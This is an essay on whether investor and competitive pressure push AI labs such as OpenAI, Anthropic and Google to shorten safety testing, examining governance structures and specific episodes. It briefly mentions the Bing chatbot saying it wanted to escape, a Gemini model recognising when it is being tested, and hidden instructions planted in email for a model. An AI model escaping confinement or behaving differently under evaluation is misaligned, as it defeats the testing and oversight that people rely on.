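In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3. One tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

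Testers also complained about how OpenAI tested its models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two of their complaints. One was that OpenAI had reportedly run a demanding test only on older, less capable models. In that test, OpenAI trains a model further on specialist data to find out how dangerous it could become in expert hands. The other was that OpenAI sometimes tested an unfinished version of a model instead of the one it released.

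Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient and the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final models. Automation could explain much of the fall from months to days, since software can run thousands of tests overnight, but it would not explain why OpenAI left out the demanding test for newer models or why testers said they lacked resources.

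### Investors or rivals

The dates are little evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o and o3 to close a funding round. It launched GPT-4o about five months before its next round. It signed the SoftBank agreement on 31 March 2025, before o3 came out, and SoftBank's published conditions did not mention the model. GPT-4, which had the longest testing period of the three, was still in testing when Microsoft announced its investment. In late September 2026, while trying to raise $30 billion, OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

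Competition is a more likely explanation for the two shortcuts than fundraising. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference began. According to The Decoder's account of the April 2025 report, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Meta and Google are Big Tech companies and xAI depended on Elon Musk, so at least part of the pressure on this independent lab came from developers with other sources of money.

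However, testers may know more about rivals than about investors. Everyone at a lab hears about a competitor's launch, while only a few executives attend investor meetings. The two motives also overlap, because a lab that falls behind Google has a weaker case to make to investors. An executive who moves up a launch to answer Google may also be thinking of the next funding round. Internal messages showing that OpenAI moved a launch to suit investors would settle the question, but none have emerged from either episode.

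Even a close match between dates would now prove little, because OpenAI raises money so often. Between October 2025 and November 2026, no day was more than seven weeks from the closing of a round, a staff share sale or a scheduled payment from SoftBank. Almost any release in that period would therefore appear to come just before or after a funding event. A better approach would compare testing times for similar models with how much cash OpenAI had at the time. If short tests followed cash shortages more closely than they followed rivals' launches, the funding explanation would be much stronger.

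### Whether a large round buys time

A lab that has completed a funding round should be able to delay a release. In August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reminded staff that the company had raised $122 billion in March and said "that gives us flexibility", according to Financial Express (2026). Without the $35 billion that Amazon has yet to pay, the round comes to $87 billion, enough to cover about two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

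A single delay costs little by comparison. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $250 million a week. If a four-week delay had wiped out that whole increase while it lasted, OpenAI would have lost about $1 billion, little more than 1 per cent of the $87 billion.

But Friar was talking about when to list the company's shares, not how long to test its models. In March she had said the money gave OpenAI "a lot of flexibility" to invest in computing and in its plans for AI. OpenAI's announcement describes a cycle in which more computing leads to better models, more customers and more money to reinvest. A company that follows this plan will spend a large round on growing faster, and may have no more time for testing than before.

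Some investments also commit a lab to future spending before it has decided how cautious to be. As part of Amazon's investment, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). The Paypers reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates might link their contribution to the November round to another computing deal.

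It is harder to say whether OpenAI's commitments grew because it had raised more. It announced the $1.4 trillion plan before the March round closed, so the plan created the need for that money. Its return to investors within seven months suggests that it expected to use the first $122 billion, but its adjusted operating losses for the two quarters after March were only $21 billion, excluding spending on buildings and equipment. It may also have raised money early, while investors were still willing, as a sensible precaution.

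Anthropic's spending commitments grew alongside its fundraising. In April 2026 it agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, and between May and October it agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm up to $120.5 billion, Hindustan Times reports. Together the two deals could cost about three and a half times the $65 billion it raised in May. But most of the payments are due later, and in October Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, by Mowshowitz's account.

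A large funding round makes it easier for a lab to delay one model. But if the lab signs big contracts on the strength of that round, it becomes harder to accept several years of slow growth. The money also does little to increase the computing power available for safety tests right away. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so money raised in May 2026 will mostly pay for machines that start work in 2027 or later. Until then, safety researchers have to compete with everyone else for the company's existing machines. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July, safety researchers received 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development.

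### Anthropic before its listing

In 2025 Anthropic was in a similar position to OpenAI, with revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, or about $1.75 lost for every dollar of revenue. But *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reports that a funding round planned at $5 billion grew to $13 billion that September and could probably have been bigger. A lab with that much investor demand has less to fear from a late model than its losses suggest, because it could lose some investors and still raise what it needs.

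A year later Anthropic hardly needed new money to cover its running costs. In the first half of 2026 its operating loss was only $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. OpenAI's losses were much larger, but the two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

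Anthropic still had reasons to keep releasing models. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, according to Yeni Safak, as it prepared to list its shares. Dagens PS reports that almost a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down the improvement of its models. Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, a model meant to answer the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Dagens PS. The company said Amodei's call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, for which current safeguards would not be enough. The release would have helped Anthropic with investors as well as against OpenAI, so we can't separate the two motives from its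 timing. The timing also isn't evidence of a safety shortcut, since a company can complete a full set of tests and still release a model at a convenient moment.

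## Whether a safety mission protects independent labs from investors

Investors can push a lab to hurry only if its managers have to listen to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told investors that a mission to benefit humanity may come before profit, and each has given a separate body power over its board. If these arrangements work, even a lab that needs money could hold back a dangerous model.

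### The case for the mission

A lab with plenty of willing investors can choose the ones who accept its mission. Anthropic was in that position by 2025, as the size of its September funding round showed. Its prospectus also warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their short, medium or long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who buy shares after reading that warning have little ground to complain when a launch is late.

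Staff also provide protection, because they can leave if a launch seems reckless. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told NPR that many people joined Anthropic because safety was its "guiding light". Anthropic's own founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*.

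Safety may also increase sales. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. If he is right, investors have no reason to object to much of the lab's safety research.

This last argument is stronger for everyday faults than for disasters. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps its data private, but it gains little from a test of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Customers may also prefer fewer restrictions. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that Kreps asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their safeguards as they compete with Chinese models that answer almost anything. The argument about investors is also limited, because people who buy shares in a booming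 company may treat its warnings as a formality.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a risky product if they think it will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The public benefit form matters most when caution would clearly lose shareholders money overall. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

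However, the public cannot make them do so. Under Delaware's corporation statute, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests. People harmed by a model, employees and customers cannot sue on this ground unless they own enough shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 2 per cent would be $30 billion, so the threshold would be $2 million, which a campaign group could afford.

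Winning such a case would be much harder. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A campaign group would have to show that no person of sound judgement would have approved the model's release. An investor suing over a delay would have to show the same about the decision to delay. The law therefore protects directors who release a model almost as much as it protects those who choose caution.

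Anthropic gave this weakness as a reason for creating its trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Publicly traded public benefit corporations also offer little precedent. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are far smaller than frontier AI labs and sell much less dangerous products.

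### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They elect directors through a single special share. According to La Nación, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, though it is usually said to appoint four. It nominates the fourth, who could cast the deciding vote, but a board committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders are likely to control this committee. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

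The founders largely choose the other three directors too. Financial Express reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that each founder has one vote on how to use them. So if the founders object, outside investors cannot elect any directors, and the trustees cannot appoint a majority.

OpenAI's arrangement gives its guardians more power on paper. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the foundation appoints every director of the business and can veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block any action that bears on safety. On safety matters, the directors must ignore investors' interests.

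| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | Three of seven alone, and a fourth with a board committee's consent | All of them |
| Power to stop a release | None directly; it can only replace directors | Its safety committee can block the release |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance shareholders, people affected and the mission | Disregard investors' interests |
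| Who can remove the guardians | All seven founders together with a majority of shareholder votes | Investors cannot |
| Ties to the company | Trustees have no financial stake | All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board |

The overlap between OpenAI's two boards weakens the foundation's control. If the company's directors approve a risky release, almost the same people then decide whether the foundation should stop it. Jesse Fried, one of the two Harvard authors, says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that the current directors would probably not do "anything crazy", but that later ones might. He also thinks that if investors disliked the 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask the state attorneys general, who oversee the non-profit, to relax it.

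Anthropic's trust was weaker than OpenAI's board from the start, which made it easier for investors to accept. Unlike the board, it could not dismiss the chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the company's top lawyer told them it could not.

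Investors were also protected at the time because a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that the trust's designers called this a "failsafe", and questions how much the trust could do if shareholders could overrule it. Fried and Reiter call the shareholders' power a "kill switch" and argue that it would stop the trustees from pushing investors too far.

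By the time Anthropic listed its shares, the rule had changed, and dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholder votes, according to NPR. Investors can no longer dissolve it alone, and any one founder can block a dissolution. The change protects the trustees from investors but makes them more dependent on the founders. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards the majority, they could dissolve the trust without any outside votes.

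### Claude Mythos and the Pentagon

Anthropic gave up some sales when it restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026. Most customers had to wait about two months for Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $890 million a week in the second quarter. If a general release of Mythos would have raised revenue by a tenth, the wait cost the company roughly $800 million in sales.

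The restriction did not visibly hurt the business. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, and the May funding round went ahead. Anthropic was short of computing power, which probably lowered the cost of the delay. The company also avoided the blame it would have faced if criminals had used Mythos to break into banks or hospitals. The announcement also worked as publicity. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that some sceptics think AI companies stress the dangers of their products to make them seem all-powerful.

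Anthropic may still have acted out of concern for safety. But a company that cared only about money could have made the same choice, since it lost little by delaying and the possible damage was large.

The dispute with the Pentagon was a harder test. Anthropic resisted letting the US military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February 2026, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security", NPR reports. The agreement the Defense Department announced with Anthropic in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, only about four days of the company's revenue at its first-quarter 2026 rate.

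The designation put much more at risk, because military suppliers might stop using Claude for fear of losing their own contracts. The dispute was still unresolved in June, just after Anthropic filed to go public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares, particularly if a dispute like this one drew attention to it. Anthropic's leaders therefore continued their dispute with the government while preparing to sell shares to the public.

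The refusal may also have helped Anthropic's business, for example by attracting staff and customers who oppose these uses of AI. Anthropic did not refuse all military work. Since November 2024 it had offered its models to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a contractor whose software the military uses to choose targets. Kreps finds that partnership hard to reconcile with the mission.

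The dispute was about what a customer could do with a model, not how long Anthropic should test one. It shows that the company's leaders will accept a commercial risk for a principle, which is some reason to expect them to accept a late launch too. But Anthropic also weakened its pause commitment while the trust was in place, so the same leaders, under the same structure, have not always kept a promise that could hurt the business.

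### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal control of the company and no duty to increase investors' profits. It dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had lost its confidence. He returned five days later, after Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had pressed for his return along with venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, according to TIME. About 700 of the 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. All but one of the original directors then left the board.

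The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for a company without him. If 91 per cent of the employees had left, the board would have been in charge of a company with few staff. The mission argument depends on staff using the threat of leaving to promote safety, but in this case they used it against the directors who were apparently the most worried about safety.

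Money may have been one reason, since many employees held valuable shares and the dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* article that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", because they will care more about profit than about the mission. But staff may also have been loyal to Altman or unconvinced by the board's brief explanation, and nobody has shown how much each motive mattered.

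Safety was apparently only part of the board's reason for dismissing Altman, and the board was not trying to stop a particular release. Gioino reports that former directors have since testified that Altman misled them. The board might have kept more of the staff's support if it had explained a specific danger to them.

A similar fight took place at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, had given independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded by giving that company everything it needed to keep selling there permanently. Fried and Reiter conclude from this that guardians of a mission can do too much as well as too little, and end up with the opposite of what they wanted.

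In both cases, the directors protecting the mission lost because someone else controlled what they needed to carry out their decision. OpenAI's directors needed its researchers, and the directors of Ben & Jerry's needed Unilever's cooperation. Stronger voting rights would not have solved either problem. However, two cases are a small sample, and one of them did not involve AI.

### The end of OpenAI's superalignment team

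OpenAI created its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

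If OpenAI gave product teams the computing power it had promised to safety researchers, it clearly cut a corner on safety. Spreading safety researchers across the company would not explain a shortage of computing power, even if, as OpenAI could argue, it brings them closer to the models they study. Leike blamed products rather than investors, but in a company that needs to show investors rapid growth, pressure from investors would appear as a focus on products.

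The team broke up six months after the directors most likely to defend it had left the board. Leike soon moved to Anthropic, so OpenAI lost a leading safety researcher to a competitor. According to the mission argument, this is how researchers would punish a careless lab. But each departure also leaves fewer people inside the lab to object the next time.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

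On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

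Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that it would have to cut corners later as the race tightened. He had worked there for only four months, which limits what he could have seen, but he left two months before he would have received his first shares, so he gave up money to speak out.

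Anthropic did not immediately answer his charges when the Associated Press asked, Fortune reports. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its models have the goals people intend, replied as an individual. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought that the risk from present models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems far more capable than people.

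When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He said neither business nor political pressure would change that. This is a stronger commitment than the company's reported response in September, but Anthropic's own leaders still judge how much confidence is enough.

Coxon blamed rivals rather than shareholders, and he thought the mission made the problem worse. If the founders believe the world is safer when Anthropic leads, they have a reason to hurry even without pressure from investors. Amodei's own view is similar. In an essay that month, he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it could leave the technology to authoritarian governments. A trust that protects the founders from investors does not remove the pressure of a race that the founders themselves think they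 must win.

### The trustees or the founders

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, described to NPR how the trust could fail. If the trustees wanted to hold back a powerful model for two months of extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces to "neutralize their control rights". Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the staff together hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so the decision could affect a great deal of their money.

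The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens this motive but does not remove it. Someone with $20 billion would still keep $4 billion, and a higher share price would also mean more money for the causes they support.

Even without dissolving the trust, the founders could often get their way. Gadinis told La Nación that the trustees "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of the directors or managers. They would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. The model could already be on sale by the time they had replaced anyone.

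One reply is that the convictions of Anthropic's founders protect the mission, and the trust hardly matters while they are in charge. The founders left OpenAI partly over safety, designed the trust themselves and voluntarily gave up some control of their board. Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes and can ignore most shareholders who want a faster launch, so on this view investors have little power over the company.

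The record so far fits this reply better than it fits the idea of a powerful trust. Gadinis credits the delay of Mythos to agreement between the trustees and the founders, so the trustees did not have to overrule anyone. The founders could have refused the Pentagon's terms without a trust. But founders' convictions can change, particularly when they come to believe that their own company must win, and the company can lose those convictions when the founders leave. According to The Standard, Anthropic expects to outlast its founders, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. An outsider would then need several years to replace the whole board, but the new directors might care less about safety.

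An open disagreement would show how much power the trust has. If the trustees threatened to replace a director over a release and management then agreed to more testing, the trust would have shown that it can influence management. If the founders responded by moving to dissolve the trust, Tallarita would be right. Listed companies have to announce when a director leaves, so outsiders would see at least part of such a dispute. Testing the founders' convictions would require a case in which Anthropic delayed a profitable model while behind its rivals and without pressure from the trustees.

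Years without open conflict between trustees and investors would be little evidence of the trust's strength. Fried expects trustees to back off when investors strongly object, so a lack of conflict may mean the trust is weak. But managers may also drop a risky plan because they know the trustees would oppose it, and outsiders would see no difference. The records of the board's safety and risk committee could distinguish these cases if they showed when its members asked for more testing and what management did next. Such records rarely become public without a lawsuit. Former OpenAI directors testified about a dismissal only because of Elon Musk's case against the company, which a jury decided in May 2026, two and a half years after the dismissal.

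## Product-line pressure inside Big Tech

Google, Meta and Microsoft fund their AI teams with profits from other products, so these teams don't have to raise the funding rounds that can hurry an independent lab. But they compete for money and computing power inside the company, and they work alongside product managers who have launch dates to meet.

### The case for a rich parent company

Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, before it had a chatbot on the market. Holding a model back that year did not reduce its existing income. A delay can still cost such a company new sales, but the company can pay its staff and suppliers without that revenue.

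A rich parent company also has more to lose from a bad release. Google took in about $224 billion from advertising in 2022. If a dangerous or offensive chatbot had cut that revenue by 1 per cent for a year, Google would have lost more than $2 billion, probably far more than a new chatbot could have earned in the same time.

Google's stake in Anthropic, worth about $200 billion in late October 2026, also reduces what Google loses if business customers switch from its Gemini models to Anthropic's Claude.

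A rich parent company's profits covered more of the cost of AI in 2022 than they do now. AI has become so expensive that even Meta sought money from a share sale in 2026. Meta could survive a failed sale by cutting its plans and relying on its advertising revenue, an option OpenAI does not have.

### LaMDA before ChatGPT

Google's best-known act of restraint, before the current race began, was withholding LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. It presented the model in May 2021 but kept it from the public for more than a year. From August 2022, small groups could try it in an app that allowed only a few set activities, such as a conversation about dogs. OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone three months later.

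Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research and took part in the decision, made the brand argument to staff in December 2022. He said Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because its reputation was at risk. People expect Google's answers to be correct, and LaMDA sometimes made things up.

Google had commercial reasons to wait as well. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and each answer uses more computing power than an ordinary search. A company that wanted only to protect its search business might also have held LaMDA back.

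Google's caution kept the technology out of its own products but not off the market. Two of the researchers behind the project, frustrated that Google would not release it, left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. Google was about as rich as it had been before ChatGPT and could have afforded to wait for years, but a competitor now had a popular chatbot. The episode is good evidence that a rich company can hold back a model while it feels safe from rivals, but it gives little reason to expect the company to keep doing so once a rival threatens it.

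### How a safety team can lose the argument

Even when a parent company is willing to wait, the people who decide when to launch may not be. The company as a whole may lose little from a delay, while the manager in charge loses a bonus, a promotion or next year's budget.

Product and safety teams can come into conflict as early as the annual budget. A product team can forecast the revenue from a new feature, while a safety team has to ask for money to prevent something that may never happen. If nothing went wrong last year, the safety team's work looks less necessary. Even at a company with plenty of cash, teams compete for computing power, because the company could rent the same chips to cloud customers. A safety team that loses out in the budget may never object to a release, because it won't have the staff to find the problem.

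A company may time a launch to an event. Google and Microsoft hold large developer conferences each spring, and Meta holds one in the autumn. If training runs late and the conference date is fixed, there is less time for testing. In the first example of the testing calculation, the best choice for the company was to test for about ten weeks. If a fixed date leaves only seven, the expected loss at release rises from about $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion. Waiting the extra three weeks would cost $600 million, so missing the event would leave the company roughly $300 million better off. A manager who would have to explain the product's absence from the event may still prefer to launch.

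Targets for adding AI to existing services also create pressure to skip separate safety tests for each new use. A model that behaves well as a chatbot may behave badly in an email program, where a stranger can send a message with hidden instructions for the model. The safety team may want to test each use separately, but the product team can reply that the model has already passed its tests. A manager who has promised AI features in ten services by the end of the year has a reason to side with the product team.

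Finally, a large company can release a model to a huge number of people at once. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A team that runs 100,000 test conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If people then hold a billion conversations a day with the model, about 1,000 a day will include a dangerous answer. Starting with 1 per cent of users would cut this to about ten a day, and the company could find the fault and stop the release. But even if a safety team gets managers to agree to a gradual release, that protection can be lost if they widen access on a fixed timetable, whatever the early results.

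A model built into a search engine or messaging app reaches people who never asked for it, including children. ChatGPT also has a very large audience, but its users chose to open it.

### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the promises this appeared to break. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than existing models. It made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

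On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report only once for each model family. Google had also fallen behind on its reports about dangerous abilities. According to Dataconomy (2025), the last one dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February.

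Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. It described the release as a "preview" and said the full report would follow when the final version was ready. But Google was also offering the model widely to American college students, so the public had access to it despite the label.

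Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, saw two possible explanations for the late document. Google might not have finished testing before it released the model, or it might have finished and withheld the results until the general release. The first would be a much more serious shortcut, but we can't determine which is right from the delay alone.

The timing of outside tests is more revealing. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to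 launch the model, though they could have led Google to fix it later.

Lack of money cannot explain any of this, because Google could easily have paid people to write six pages sooner or given the institute a few weeks with the model. More likely, Google did not want to wait, or nobody with power over the launch date cared enough about the document.

Other companies also fell short on safety reporting that spring. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its research assistant, weeks after releasing the product. It then declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. An independent lab and two Big Tech companies, facing the same rivals, therefore had similar lapses within a few months.

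### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft has its own safety reviewers and also shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with OpenAI, whose models it put into its products. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's process in 2021. The board was supposed to review powerful models before their first release or their use in a product.

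In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft did so without the board's approval. He also said that after users reported strange behaviour, the board did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4, and that the board had approved the test only afterwards, according to Roose (2024). It stressed that the test was small. The first version of the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, includes only the denial.

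It is unclear whether Microsoft forgot to seek the board's approval or deliberately skipped it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If the team running the test instead did not know that it needed approval, the problem was a weak procedure, which is easier to fix than a willingness to overrule warnings.

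Before Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023, OpenAI also warned it that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Soon after the launch, the chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Microsoft responded within days by limiting conversation length.

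Microsoft argued in its defence that some faults appear only in public use. "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," said Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The example of the one-in-a-million fault supports his point. But testing on the public protects people only if the company acts on what it learns, and Fortune reports that users in India seem to have used the chatbot months earlier and that some of them had complained.

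GPT-4 has a reputation for long testing, but the public was already using it during the last part of its six months of testing. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version for the five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, according to Fortune.

In this case the richer company seems to have pushed harder than the lab that needed money. OpenAI had a seat on the board and may have objected, but Microsoft was paying for much of its computing power and was about to invest billions more. A lab in that position would struggle to insist on a review. Product pressure at a large company can therefore weaken safety checks at an independent lab, even when the lab's own managers are in no hurry.

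### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the Reuters report as carried by Dawn, the rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give false medical information and argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

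Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently and said the company had not yet revised other passages Reuters had pointed out. Meta declined to release the new version.

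This case differs from the other two because Meta did carry out a review. According to the document, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Besides being overruled, a safety team can come to accept the product team's view of what is normal. Extra weeks of testing would not have helped, because a tester following those rules would have marked a romantic reply to a child as allowed.

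Meta earns more from advertising when people spend longer in its apps, and a flirtatious chatbot may keep them there. That is a possible financial motive, but the document does not show that anyone at Meta wrote the rules for that reason, so we can call them a serious safety failure but cannot be sure they were a safety shortcut.

Companies that don't depend on advertising can also harm young users. In the same month, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility.

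### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google handled its next flagship more carefully. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity organisations, through the Fairwind programme. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get access next. Google gave no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*).

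Google's documentation has also improved since 2025. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it covers the risk that people could lose control of the model. Mowshowitz (*Gemini 4 Argon*) counts 217 pages, plus a 14-page model card. He welcomes the detail but complains that Google sometimes compares Argon with whichever older model makes it look better. He also notes that Argon is much more likely than its predecessors to recognise when it is being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

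The obvious motive for the restriction is safety. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a head start lets defenders repair their systems first. Anthropic had used the same approach with Mythos in April. Google may also have wanted to avoid blame, since several AI companies had reported serious incidents with their models over the summer.

The limited release also suited Google commercially. In early September, Shao (2026) reported that Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship Gemini Pro model. Announcing Argon at the end of the month let Google show that it had a new flagship, and gain some of the publicity of a launch, before it was ready to offer the model to everyone. It published introductory prices at the same time, so it was already seeking customers. Google continued its safety work during the restricted release and published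 a post on it, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), 13 days after the announcement.

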